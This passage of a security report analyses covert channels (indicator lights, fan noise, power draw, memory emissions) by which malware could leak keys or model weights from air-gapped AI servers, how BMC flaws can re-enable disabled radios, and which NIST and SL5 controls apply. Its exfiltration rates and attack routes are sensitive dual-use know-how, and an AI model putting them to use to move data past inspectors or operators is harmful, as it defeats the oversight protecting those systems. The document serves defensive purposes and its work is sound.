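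| Processor's magnetic field | Magnetic sensor | 1.5 m | 40 | Ordinary computers |
| Hard drive noise | Microphone | 2 m | 3 | Ordinary computers |
| Server rack's power draw | Sensor at a nearby outlet | Same circuit | 1 | Server rack |
| USB power | Phone on a charging cable, or a view of a USB mouse | Cable length, or line of sight | 0.25 (phone) or 1 (mouse) | Ordinary computers |
| Fan noise | Phone | 8 m | 0.25 | Ordinary computers |

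Some of these channels matter less for AI servers. The large Dell models have no hard drives, and nobody needs to leave a monitor or mouse connected. The USB power channel requires administrator rights and something plugged into the port, so keeping the ports empty would largely prevent it. Choi and colleagues also picked up a radio signal from the USB cable, but their antenna was touching the cable.

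Removing a server's speaker leaves at least two sources of sound that malware can control, the fans and the power supply, which are harder to do without. Besides the fan channel, Guri cites a method that uses sound from the power supply and needs no audio hardware.

The SMU study, *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis* (Wolf, Larson and Thornton, 2026), is the only one of these experiments on a server rack. The researchers ran the sending program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others, and read the signal from a nearby outlet on the same circuit breaker. They sent one bit per second and calculated that their reading method could support at most 7.63 bits per second.

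Little else was running at the time. Wolf and colleagues added simulated noise about six times as powerful as the signal and still read more than 95% of the data correctly, but they had not yet properly tested the method with other servers running. In an AI data center, thousands of accelerators change their power use at once, which would probably drown out a single server's signal. Removing the server's power sensors would not stop the leak, because the receiver was at the wall.

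As the objection says, a server can still emit signals no matter which parts are removed. Shielding blocks much more than removing parts does. MIRI calculates that a millimeter of steel is more than enough to absorb radio waves like those sent from computer memory in BitJabber, and that a single metal panel blocks nearly all ultrasound. A real enclosure is weakest at its doors and the openings for air, water and cables. Low-frequency magnetic signals can also get through the metal, and one experiment sent 40 bits per second out of a metal cage to a sensor 1.5 meters away.

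A metal enclosure built to block signals from the memory also blocks most signals from radios, speakers and lights. Removing those parts then matters mainly when the receiver is inside the enclosure, such as a technician's phone, or when somebody leaves a door open. Without an enclosure, removing them eliminates the easiest channels but leaves the memory, which can send data faster than any of them except the radio.

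### How long would a theft take?

A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each contains eight trillion bits. At 4,000 bits per second, the drive light would take about 63 years to send the model, but less than a tenth of a second to send a 256-bit encryption key. The table below gives the same calculation for other channels, assuming that each works without interruption or errors.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | Page of 2,000 characters | Trillion one-byte parameters |
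|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 per hour | 32 hours | 83 days | 110 million years |
| Fan noise | 0.25 | 17 minutes | 18 hours | 1 million years |
| Server rack's power draw | 1 | 4 minutes | 4.4 hours | 250,000 years |
| Main-board speaker | 20 | 13 seconds | 13 minutes | 13,000 years |
| Drive light | 4,000 | 0.06 seconds | 4 seconds | 63 years |
| Memory, close to the machine | 300,000 | Under a millisecond | 0.05 seconds | 10 months |
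| Wi-Fi | 100 million | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | 22 hours |

Memory is the only ordinary part in the table that could send a full set of weights within a few years. It would take ten months, which is short enough to worry about, especially if the thief would accept a compressed copy. But the thief would need to keep a receiver very close to the same server for all that time.

If 10,000 nodes each sent a different part of the model at 4,000 bits per second, the transfer time would in theory fall from 63 years to about 2.3 days. The attacker would have to receive all 10,000 signals and tell them apart.

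With lights, an attacker would have to see each one separately. Loughry and Umphress used a lens ten centimeters across to focus a single light onto a single detector. An attacker would need thousands of such detectors, or very fast cameras with a view of every rack. Rows of racks block each other from view, so the attacker would need receivers in every aisle.

When lights blend together, their signals add up. Loughry and Umphress simulated the combined signal from just ten lights and found it extremely complicated. They say it may be impossible to separate random signals of this kind, although regular patterns in real data could help. They left the question open.

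Radio waves, sound and power lines have a different problem, because all the senders share the same medium. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If one server's signal arrives as strong as the noise, S/N is 1 and C equals B. If 10,000 equally strong servers send to the same antenna in the same band, S/N rises to 10,000, but C rises to only about 13 times B, so the attacker gets about 13 times as much data as from one server.

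The gain would be larger if each signal were very weak, and several antennas in different places would also help. But most of the 10,000 servers would be too far from any one antenna, because the signals from memory faded after about three meters, which covers only a few racks. Someone who can infect 10,000 servers and hide receivers throughout the building probably has easier ways to steal the weights, such as carrying out a drive.

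None of this protects small secrets such as keys, because one sender and one receiver are enough to leak them. Malware can also pass a key through the cluster's internal network to whichever machine is closest to the receiver. If an operator removes the lights from 9,999 servers but misses the last one, the key may still leak through that server's light, although the weights are safe from this channel.

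Research secrets can be almost as small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that valuable ideas are not necessarily hard to steal, and that some of the most important have no natural "size defense". Their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training system is larger, with tens of thousands of lines of code. Leaking 30,000 lines of 40 characters each would take about 40 minutes through the drive light and five and a half days through the speaker.

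A stolen idea can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model, because the thief can apply it to several generations of new models. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that applying it takes computing power, data and skilled engineers.

### Is a leak of a few kilobits per second acceptable?

If the weights were the only thing that needed protecting, an operator could keep leaks slow instead of stopping them completely. MIRI argues for tolerating leaks of a few thousand bits per second, but for a different purpose. Its survey covers a hypothetical international agreement that limits how countries or companies use AI chips, where inspectors monitor the cables in and out of a data center and the owner might try to get data past them.

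The cheating that MIRI worries about requires moving a lot of data. An owner might secretly train a model across several groups of servers, or run a forbidden model for outside users. MIRI considers a few thousand bits per second useless for the usual way of training across many machines and almost useless for secretly running a model, especially if inspectors also wipe the servers' memory regularly. At 5,000 bits per second, moving even a fairly small model of 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years.

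Inspectors also have to expect hidden equipment, which can send data far faster than malware that uses a server's normal parts. MIRI cites purpose-built devices that sent 800,000 bits per second through 0.7 meters of air using ultrasound, and 17 million through about six centimeters of steel. It estimates that electrical signals in cooling water could carry hundreds of thousands of bits per second, and vibrations picked up by optical fiber could carry millions.

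Metal walls alone can't keep all of these leaks below a few thousand bits per second. MIRI calculates that a power cable could still carry between 10,000 and 67,000 bits per second at the low frequencies that a typical high-security filter lets through. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, so the total could reach 4.3 million bits per second. MIRI proposes adding electrical noise to the cables, along with sensors that can subtract this noise and detect any hidden signal.

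MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price, not counting guards and inspections. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on it. Trying to prevent all leaks would cost much more.

The drive light, at 4,000 bits per second, would be under MIRI's limit of 5,000. Every speaker and temperature sensor in the experiments above would also be under the limit, although the combined signals from many servers might exceed it. An inspector who accepts this limit would therefore have little reason to insist on removing these parts from a single machine.

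A company guarding against theft can't accept the same limit, because a 256-bit key could leak in about a twentieth of a second. In some ways its task is easier, since it controls the building and chooses its own servers, while MIRI's inspectors must assume that the owner has hidden equipment in them. However, random inspections work in MIRI's scenario largely because the owner loses if inspectors detect cheating even once, whereas a thief may need to succeed only once. The company can replace a stolen key when it discovers the theft, but by then the thief may have used the key to decrypt a copied drive.

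## Is switching a part off as good as removing it?

Switching a part off with software is not as good as removing it, because malware that controls the server may be able to switch the part back on. Unplugging a part or cutting its connection is about as good as removing it, unless an attacker can open the server's case.

Switching a radio off in software still protects fairly well against someone trying to break into a server that has no malware yet, because an outsider can't attack a radio that is really off. It protects poorly against malware already on the server sending data out, and that threat is the main reason to remove parts from an air-gapped machine.

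Switching a part off matters only when the operator's control over software has failed, and the failure that let malware in may also let it switch the part back on. Allowing only approved software on the servers doesn't make the setting more useful, because while that control holds, nothing could misuse the part even if it were left on.

### Seven ways to disable a part

The table lists seven methods, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

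| Method | Who can undo it | What they must do | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system setting | An administrator, or malware with the same rights | Change the setting | A log entry, which the malware may delete |
| Firmware or BMC setting | Anyone who controls the BMC or the startup firmware | Change the setting, possibly from another building | A log entry, which an attacker who controls the BMC may delete |
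| Permanent fuse in a chip | Someone who can replace the chip or, in some designs, a remote attacker | Replace the chip, or find a flaw that makes it ignore the fuse | Solder marks, or nothing if the attacker used a flaw |
| Unplugged module or antenna | Anyone alone with the server for a few minutes | Plug it back in | A visible part, and perhaps a record that the case was open |
| Cut connection | Someone with soldering skills | Bridge the cut | A repair, visible under magnification |
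| Depopulated part | Someone with soldering skills and the missing part | Solder the part into its place | A part where other boards have empty pads |
| Board designed without the part | Someone who can add the part and its wiring | Attach both to a board with no place for them | Extra parts and wires |

A permanent fuse is a tiny link inside a chip that the manufacturer burns out with an electrical pulse and nobody can restore. Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers already use such fuses to give an accelerator a key that identifies it. A chipmaker could also use one to disable a radio. How well this works depends mostly on what the fuse controls. If burning it cuts the radio's power, an attacker has to replace the chip. If the chip's software reads the fuse and leaves the radio off, a flaw in that software might let an attacker turn the radio on remotely. A buyer can't see the fuse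 and usually has to trust the manufacturer's description of it, so unplugging the radio module is safer.

A technician can unplug a module in a few minutes. Unplugging the whole module is much better than removing only its antenna, because a radio without an antenna still transmits weakly, perhaps far enough to reach a phone next to the server. The technician should also take the module away, because an intruder could plug in a module left in the case without having to bring one.

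Cutting a connection works well for a speaker with two wires. It is harder with a radio chip on a circuit board, where the connection may run through an inner layer. A mistake could ruin an expensive board, and the work may void the warranty.

Leaving a part off an existing board design leaves empty metal pads, so an intruder with the right part knows where to solder it. The server's firmware may also still contain the software to run the part. A board designed without the part gives an intruder neither advantage, but the manufacturer has to pay for a new design.

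However, if the server has a working USB port inside the case, as Dell's XE9780 does, an intruder can plug in a radio adapter instead of restoring the original part. Paying for a board without a radio therefore gives an operator little protection against intruders if that port is left working.

Settings can also change without an attacker. A firmware update or factory reset may restore the defaults, and a replacement board may arrive with its radio switched on. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that hardware in large AI data centers fails every day and sometimes every hour, so spare parts arrive constantly. These spares can undo physical removal too if the operator orders custom servers but keeps ordinary boards as replacements.

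### Why the BMC is the weak point

A software switch is only as secure as the software that controls it, and on a server the BMC has much of that control. It can change the server's startup settings, install firmware and control how the machine starts. On Dell servers with the Quick Sync 2 wireless module, a BMC setting also turns the radio on and off.

NVIDIA relies on baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in its own AI servers. Its security researchers examined a BMC firmware package that is common in data centers, working without the source code from a copy of the firmware taken from a device. They found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

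Some of the flaws gave the researchers the complete database of BMC users and their passwords. Another let them run their own code on the BMC without logging in. This attack was not difficult to build because the firmware lacked several protections that are standard in modern systems. Once they controlled the BMC, they could take over the server's main operating system without its password.

They also used the BMC to change startup settings stored on the main board, and confirmed in a test that this could turn off Secure Boot. This is the closest result to a disabled radio, because operators also set Secure Boot for security and expect it to stay that way. NVIDIA does not report trying to reactivate a radio or any other part. But if only a similar startup setting keeps a radio off, an attacker with the same access could probably turn it back on.

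The operator might never find out, because BMCs often run outside the systems that monitor the rest of a data center. NVIDIA warns that a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect. An operator can have each BMC send its log to a separate machine, where an intruder can't easily delete entries. But an attacker who controls the BMC may be able to stop it from sending them.

NVIDIA worked with American Megatrends (AMI), which makes the firmware, to fix the flaws. Many other manufacturers use the same firmware, so the problem was not limited to NVIDIA's servers. Dell has its own BMC software, so these flaws probably do not affect the Dell servers described earlier, but Dell's software may have others.

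Attackers have already exploited at least one BMC flaw. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software that lets attackers bypass the login remotely. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

An attacker can use the flaw to create a new administrator account without a password. The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* lists Asus, Gigabyte, HPE and Lenovo among the manufacturers affected. NIST's official record, *CVE-2024-54085*, sets the deadline for applying the manufacturer's remedy or stopping use of the product at July 16, three weeks after the listing.

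NVIDIA recommends that operators keep BMCs on an isolated network, install updates quickly, watch for unexpected changes, and ask suppliers how they build and test the firmware. This is good advice, but it works less well against an attacker who wants to use a covert channel, because that attacker already has malware inside the air gap and isolation from the internet does not stop them. The malware may be able to reach the BMC over the management network or through the BMC's internal connection to the main processors.

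Updates help only against known flaws, and the operator of an air-gapped system has to test each update and carry it in. Guo and Tomlinson point out that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack using it has fallen sharply since 2018. They also expect AI to help attackers exploit undisclosed flaws.

The size of an AI cluster makes the problem worse. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management systems can cascade across a cluster. An attacker who controls those systems might switch on thousands of disabled radios at once. If the radios had been removed, an intruder would have to open the servers one by one to put them back.

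### Covering or slowing the lights

Lights need separate treatment because a large data center has hundreds of thousands of them and technicians use them every day. Turning the lights off with a software setting has the same weakness as turning off a radio that way, since the BMC controls at least some of the lights. An operator who wants more protection can remove the lights, cover them, or add circuits that limit how fast they can change.

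Removal gives the strongest protection but has the greatest drawbacks, because several suppliers have to cooperate and technicians lose the lights completely. It fails if even one light remains or if someone later installs a spare part that has one.

The cheapest cover is black tape, which Loughry and Umphress call effective but inelegant. The tape costs almost nothing, but at five seconds per light, covering the roughly 400,000 lights on ten thousand XE9780s would take about 560 hours. Hot air can also loosen the glue, and a technician may peel off a piece to read the light and forget to replace it. New fans and power supplies arrive without tape.

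An opaque door on the rack covers every light, and a technician can still open it to see them. But air-cooled servers need a lot of air, so their racks usually have doors full of holes, which also let light through. Solid doors are more practical for racks cooled mostly by liquid.

The building's walls also hide the equipment from people outside. Loughry and Umphress found it surprisingly easy to see racks of equipment through the lit windows of office towers in the evening. A data center without windows prevents this at no extra cost, but it doesn't stop a camera in the aisle.

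Loughry and Umphress prefer the third option, a circuit that slows the light down. The circuit keeps the light on for at least one and a half times the length of a single bit, so the light shows activity without revealing the data. A more cautious design keeps it on for the length of a whole character. The light still flickers when data is flowing, so technicians can use it as before.

The circuit is probably cheap if the manufacturer includes it in the design, but adding it to a finished server is impractical. The limit on how fast the light can blink also has to be in hardware, because malware that controls the BMC can remove a limit set by the BMC's software.

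Loughry and Umphress designed this remedy mainly against accidental leaks, but most lights on AI servers probably don't reveal data accidentally. The remedy is much weaker against malware. Loughry and Umphress acknowledge that a patient attacker could still send data slowly through such a light.

How slowly depends on the shortest time allowed between changes. If each change carries one bit, the time needed to leak a secret is

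t = n × T / L

where n is the number of bits, T is the shortest time between changes, and L is the number of lights that the malware controls and the receiver can see. The table gives the results for a 256-bit key, for a single light and for the 43 lights that an XE9780 can have outside its front panel and network ports. More efficient signaling could be somewhat faster.

| Shortest time between changes | One light | 43 lights |
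|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 second | 4 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1 minute | 4 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 11 days | 6 hours |

The 20 milliseconds in the first row is typical of the front-panel lights on the routers that Loughry and Umphress measured. At that speed, a single light would need about 5,000 years to send a model with a trillion one-byte parameters. Slow lights therefore protect the weights well but not keys, because a light slow enough to delay the theft of a key by weeks would be too slow to help a technician find a fault. An operator who worries about keys needs to cover or remove the lights.

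Loughry and Umphress also suggest lights that stay off when nobody needs them. This could work well if a technician has to press a button that physically connects the lights to power. Malware could then signal with the lights only while the technician is there, although the technician's phone could still receive the signal. Another suggestion is liquid crystal displays, which typically take tens of milliseconds to change. These are more expensive and harder to read from across a room, and the table shows that they would still be fast enough to leak a key.

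### What NIST's controls accept

Most of the relevant security rules accept disabling a part instead of removing it, and few specify how to disable it. The best known are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, a catalog of security measures, or controls, each with its own code. Many controls have blanks for an organization to fill in, such as which devices or rooms they apply to.

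The table compares four of these controls with the SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues and with RAND's benchmark for the same security level.

| Rule | Parts concerned | Requirement | Is a software setting enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-18(3) | Built-in wireless networking | Disable it if nobody is meant to use it | Probably |
| NIST SC-15(3) | Cameras, microphones and meeting equipment | Disable or remove them in secure work areas | Probably |
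| NIST SC-41 | Ports and input or output devices that the organization lists | Disable or remove them, physically or logically | Yes, if the organization chooses "logically" |
| NIST SC-42 | Sensors, mainly in phones and tablets | Ban the devices, or ban switching on their sensors remotely | Yes, if the organization bans only remote activation |
| SL5 draft standard | Wireless devices, cameras and microphones | Keep them out of protected areas | Unclear for built-in radios |
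| RAND's SL5 benchmark | Speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules and similar parts | Remove or disable them physically | No |

NIST's control for radios, AC-18(3), requires organizations to "disable, when not intended for use," any wireless networking built into a device before they issue or deploy it. NIST gives no method, so turning off the radio in the operating system would probably satisfy the control. A related control, AC-18(4), has the organization decide which users may change wireless settings. That is sensible for office laptops, where the usual problem is an employee turning the Wi-Fi back on, but malware with administrator rights can change the settings anyway.

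SC-15(3) requires an organization to "disable or remove" collaborative computing devices in the secure work areas it names. NIST uses that term for devices that include cameras, microphones and remote meeting equipment. NIST is mostly concerned about eavesdropping on conversations here, so its examples don't include a speaker or buzzer. The basic version of the control, SC-15, also requires a device to show people nearby when it is in use. Manufacturers often do this with a small light, so a rule meant to limit microphones can add a light that an air-gapped site might also want to remove.

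SC-41 is the only one of the four that ranks the options. It directs organizations to disable or remove connection ports and input or output devices, either "physically" or "logically" (through software). NIST calls the physical option "the stronger action". SC-41 gives USB ports and disc drives as examples, but each organization writes its own list. An operator could reasonably include speakers and microphones, since they are output and input devices.

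SC-42 is the least useful for servers. An organization can use it to ban devices that sense their surroundings from certain areas, or to ban turning on those devices' sensors remotely. NIST says the control is about mobile devices such as phones and tablets, and mentions their microphones, cameras, GPS and motion sensors. An organization could use it to keep a technician's phone out of the server room. The control was clearly not written for a server's temperature sensors, and applying it to them literally would make little sense because the fans depend on those sensors.

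### The SL5 draft and rooms for classified information

The SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, goes further than SP 800-53 on radios. It would keep inside a physically hardened "Red Zone" every machine that can reach protected AI models or secrets over a network. It would ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment from that zone. All equipment there would have to use cables, "with wireless capabilities physically removed or disabled".

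The wording is ambiguous. If "physically" applies to both verbs, a software setting is not enough. If it applies only to "removed", an operator could comply by switching the radio off in the BMC. The first reading matches RAND's benchmark and better fits the standard's purpose, which is to stop attackers who could probably break into a BMC. The standard is still at version 0.1, so Thiergart and colleagues could fix the ambiguity by adding one word.

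The rule will probably affect offices more than server rooms. Red Zones also include the places where staff connect to the protected network, and the computers on their desks are far more likely than a large GPU server to have Wi-Fi, a microphone and a camera.

Thiergart and colleagues have no rule about indicator lights or speakers, but they try to keep signals inside the room. They allow a window only if a safety code requires it, and it must stay shut and be shielded against radio waves and light. The walls must muffle sound enough to prevent eavesdropping. These measures should stop someone outside from seeing a light or hearing a buzzer. The ban on wireless devices keeps out phones and smartwatches, as long as people obey it.

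A security camera in the room could still record the lights. The draft's ban on cameras is in a rule about equipment for meetings and collaboration, and Thiergart and colleagues do not say whether it includes security cameras. An operator who needs cameras in the aisles should cover the lights or point the cameras away from them.

Machines that process the protected models also need a shielded rack. Thiergart and colleagues want it to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. They have not settled whether every such rack needs the full amount. The rack would also be a backup if somebody switched a radio back on in software, because it would block much of the signal. It may not hide the indicator lights, because shielded equipment often has metal honeycomb over its air vents, which stops radio waves but lets light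 through.

Much of this comes from the US rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms that hold the most sensitive classified intelligence. The main directive for them is ICD 705. According to a summary by Thiergart and colleagues, the rules cover wall and window construction, entry control, alarms, soundproofing, and protection against electromagnetic leaks. They apply mainly to rooms, and the summary includes no requirement to remove lights or speakers from the computers inside.

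The government also inspects and approves its own rooms. Under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager would inspect and approve the company's rooms. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

### NIST's draft for AI data centers

SP 800-239, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, analyzes how AI data centers differ from scientific supercomputers and what threats they face. It was open for public comment from July to September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson describe firmware attacks as among the most significant of these threats. Firmware runs with high privileges, and malicious code in it can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disks. Guo and Tomlinson base their list of BMC weaknesses on NVIDIA's analysis.

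Guo and Tomlinson do not discuss radios, indicator lights, speakers or microphones. They limit the draft to the computing environment and leave the building, power, cooling and supply chain to a separate project. Parts on a circuit board could fall under either, so both projects might leave them out.

They also write that AI data centers lack established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in its survey of existing standards, and found that data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations outside classified sites. It advises operators to start with SP 800-53 and add their own requirements.

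SC-41 is probably the best place to add a requirement for physical removal. An operator could choose "physically" and list radios, speakers, buzzers and microphones by name, along with any lights it wants removed. The wording "disable or remove" would still let a supplier cut a wire or unplug a module instead of removing the part, so an operator that wants the parts gone must also require removal in the purchase contract.

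## What does a data center lose without lights, beeps and sensors?

A data center loses almost nothing by removing buzzers and wireless modules. Removing the lights makes repairs slower and mistakes more likely, though the extra labor is small even in a very large cluster. Most of the sensors have to stay because they protect the hardware from heat and electrical faults.

| Part | What operators lose | Substitute | Cost of removal |
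|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzer | An alarm that is hard to hear over the fans | Alerts from the BMC | Almost none |
| Optional wireless module | Managing the server from a phone | A laptop and a cable | Almost none |
| Locator light | A quick way to find one server among thousands | Labels, maps and scanners | A few minutes per repair, and probably more mistakes |
| Fault lights | A quick way to find the failed part | Part numbers from the BMC and a printed diagram | Small, but somebody has to rewrite the repair procedures |
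| Network link lights | Immediate confirmation that a cable works | Port status from the switch | Depends on how often links fail |
| Temperature, current and fan-speed sensors | Automatic protection against damage | None | Too high |

### One repair, from alarm to new part

NVIDIA (2025) describes typical repairs in the service manual for its DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs and 12 power supplies. Staff don't need an indicator light for the first steps in replacing a failed power supply, because the BMC reports the supply's number over the network and they order the replacement from NVIDIA.

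The technician bringing the new part has to find the right server among rows of identical machines. A colleague can switch on the server's locator light remotely, or the technician can press a button on the front. On Dell's XE7740, for example, the button also flashes a light on the back, which helps when working on the power supplies there.

The technician looks for the power supply with a solid amber light, which means it has failed. Healthy ones show solid green. Before unplugging and removing the failed unit, the technician checks that at least six others are green, since the server needs six to run at full capacity. The technician then has to insert the replacement within 30 seconds to avoid disrupting the airflow. Its green light is the first sign that it works, and the BMC then confirms it.

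A technician could find a failed power supply without lights, because the BMC identifies each unit by number and the manual has a diagram of their positions. But it is easier to pull the wrong one of 12 identical units when no amber light marks the failed one.

NVIDIA already relies on diagrams for some parts inside the case. If a memory module fails, software reports its position, such as "CPU1 D1", and a diagram on the lid of the motherboard tray shows where that is. To reach it, the technician has to unplug every cable from the tray, so NVIDIA advises labeling them first. After the cables are plugged back in, network link lights show immediately whether each one is working again. Without the lights, the technician would need a laptop or a colleague to check the ports from the switch.

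Some official procedures offer no alternative to the lights. NVIDIA's (2025) manual for the DGX GB200, a rack-scale system, gives technicians only one way to find a failed power supply, which is to look for its amber light. For a failed drive, it gives only software methods and a diagram of the slots. The power shelf also reports the health of its power supplies over the network, so an operator whose servers have no lights could write its own procedure.

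A beep would help little with any of these repairs, because NVIDIA requires anyone working near a B300 to wear hearing protection, and the BMC sends the same alarm to staff in another building.

### How Redfish switches on a locator light

Operators can switch on a locator light through Redfish, an open standard from the industry association DMTF for managing servers from different manufacturers over a network. OpenBMC, an open-source software project for BMCs, documents how this works:

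1. The operator's software asks the BMC to set a property called LocationIndicatorActive to "true" for a particular server or part.
2. The BMC looks up which group of lights belongs to it.
3. The BMC marks that group as active.
4. A program on the BMC turns on the lights in the group, either solid or blinking, according to a file written for that server model.

The part being located can be as small as a single power supply, according to OpenBMC's *Implement LocationIndicatorActive for PowerSupplies*. After the repair, somebody sets `LocationIndicatorActive` back to "false".

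When software detects a fault, it marks the part as not working, and the BMC turns on the fault light. Redfish reports the same fault in the part's health status, so the operator still gets the information if the light is missing.

OpenBMC allows a group of indicator lights to be empty, so a manufacturer could probably omit the lights from a board without rewriting this software. However, a request to turn on the group would then appear to succeed even though nothing lit up.

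A request to turn on a server's identification light can fail unnoticed. Foreman, an open-source tool for managing servers, had a bug that sent the value "On" where an older Redfish property required "Lit". The light stayed off, and Foreman reported no error. A repair procedure should therefore include a second way to identify the server, whether or not it has lights.

Removing one light can remove several signals, because some servers use the same light for more than one purpose. On one Supermicro model, a front light turns red for a fault and blue to show the server's location. The blue light is solid if someone turned it on at the server and blinks if someone turned it on through the BMC.

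### What could replace the lights

The simplest substitute is a printed label on every rack and server, plus a map that shows where each machine is. Keeping the map up to date is hard when staff move servers often. Oxide addresses this by having each server report its serial number and location. The serial number is stored permanently in a chip, and the server determines its location when it starts, for example over the management network. The operator's records can then stay current without manual entry.

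A handheld barcode scanner can compare the label with the repair order and warn the technician if they do not match. This probably prevents mistakes better than a light, because the technician gets a clear yes or no before touching anything. However, many scanners have a radio or a camera, which an air-gapped site tries to keep out. Such a site would need a simple laser scanner that loads its repair list over a cable.

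A small screen on each rack could show a message such as "server 3, power supply 7". The screen should get its information from a separate system, because malware on the servers could otherwise use the screen to send signals, as it could with an indicator light.

Operators could also adopt Loughry and Umphress's suggestion of powering the lights only when a technician needs them, for example by putting a key switch on each rack. A rack holds about four servers the size of Dell's XE9780. If 1% of servers need a repair each month, a technician visits a given rack about once every two years. With one-hour visits, the lights would have power for about half an hour a year. However, malware might fake a fault to bring a technician to the rack.

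For repairs that require a shutdown, the operator can also add a free check by switching the server off remotely and having the technician confirm that its fans have stopped before unplugging it.

### How often do AI servers need repair?

Published failure rates vary widely, partly because operators count different things. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2% of GPU servers crashed each month over two years, and 5% in the worst case. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them caused by hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 servers.

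| Cluster | Event | Monthly rate per 100 servers | Monthly events in 50,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Server crash | 2 (5 at worst) | 1,000 (2,500 at worst) |
| Meta | Interrupted training | 7 | 3,450 |
| Lablup | Any recorded failure | 15 | 7,400 |

Many of these failures do not need a technician. Ten of the 17 in Lablup's cluster came with a GPU error code, and the standard response to each of those codes is a restart or reset, which staff can do remotely. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, while the figure was 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

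IBM's crashes are probably the best guide to hands-on work, because the main causes were hardware failures. The most common was a failure of the board that holds the GPUs, which the manufacturer usually has to repair or replace. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules fairly quickly. It is therefore reasonable to assume that 1% of servers need a hands-on repair each month, though the true figure may be higher.

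Estimates for network links differ even more. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. That is roughly 1,700 failures a month. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's figure that 0.057% of links between servers and switches fail each month, which would be 57 failures in a cluster of the same size. Technicians would handle about two failed links a day at Alibaba's rate but dozens at the higher rate, which would make the loss of link lights a serious problem.

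### Extra minutes and wrong servers

Suppose a data center has 50,000 nodes, 1% of them need a hands-on repair each month, and each visit takes five minutes longer without lights. The extra time in hours is

H = N × p × m / 60

where N is the number of nodes, p is the share that need a visit each month, and m is the number of extra minutes per visit. This gives 500 visits and about 42 staff hours a month, roughly a quarter of one full-time job. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

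| Nodes repaired per month | 2 extra minutes | 5 extra minutes | 15 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 hours | 42 hours | 125 hours |
| 2% | 33 hours | 83 hours | 250 hours |
| 5% | 83 hours | 208 hours | 625 hours |

At $100 an hour, 42 hours cost about $4,200 a month, or one dollar per server per year, which is negligible for machines this expensive.

Disconnecting the wrong server could cost much more. In most large training systems, every GPU has to restart from the last saved copy of the model if one server drops out. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart takes up to ten minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which wastes about 17,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one mistake costs about $33,000, not counting the cost of redoing the work done since the last saved copy.

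If removing the lights led technicians to disconnect the wrong server on 1% of visits, they would make five such mistakes a month. If each mistake stopped a job of that size, the total cost would be about $167,000 a month, or 40 times the cost of the extra labor. A rate of one mistake in 4,000 visits would cost as much as the extra labor.

The 1% is an assumption, and the real figure could be far lower. But human error is common in data centers. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found twice as many human errors as hardware errors in incidents with Facebook's network devices, though these were not specifically cases of someone disconnecting the wrong machine.

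Operators that can restart only part of a training job would lose less. Salpekar and colleagues developed a training method that does this and cuts the delay to three minutes, which would reduce the cost of a mistake to about $10,000. They estimate that a job with 100,000 GPUs already fails every 18 minutes, or about 2,400 times a month, so five more failures would hardly be noticeable.

Mistakes also waste technicians' time. Removing the GPU assembly from one eight-GPU server takes two people and a lifting device, and they have to switch the server off and disconnect every external cable, according to Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex*. Liquid-cooled trays take even more work. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* lists kits for draining and refilling the coolant, and a nitrogen supply.

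An operator that removes the lights should therefore worry more about mistakes than about lost time. Scanning a label before every repair might take 30 seconds, or about four hours a month for 500 visits. That would be worth the time if it prevented one wrong disconnection every few years.

### Why most sensors have to stay

An AI server without temperature sensors could overheat and ruin its components. Each of the eight GPUs in a Dell XE9780 can use as much power as a small space heater, and the fans have to respond when the load changes.

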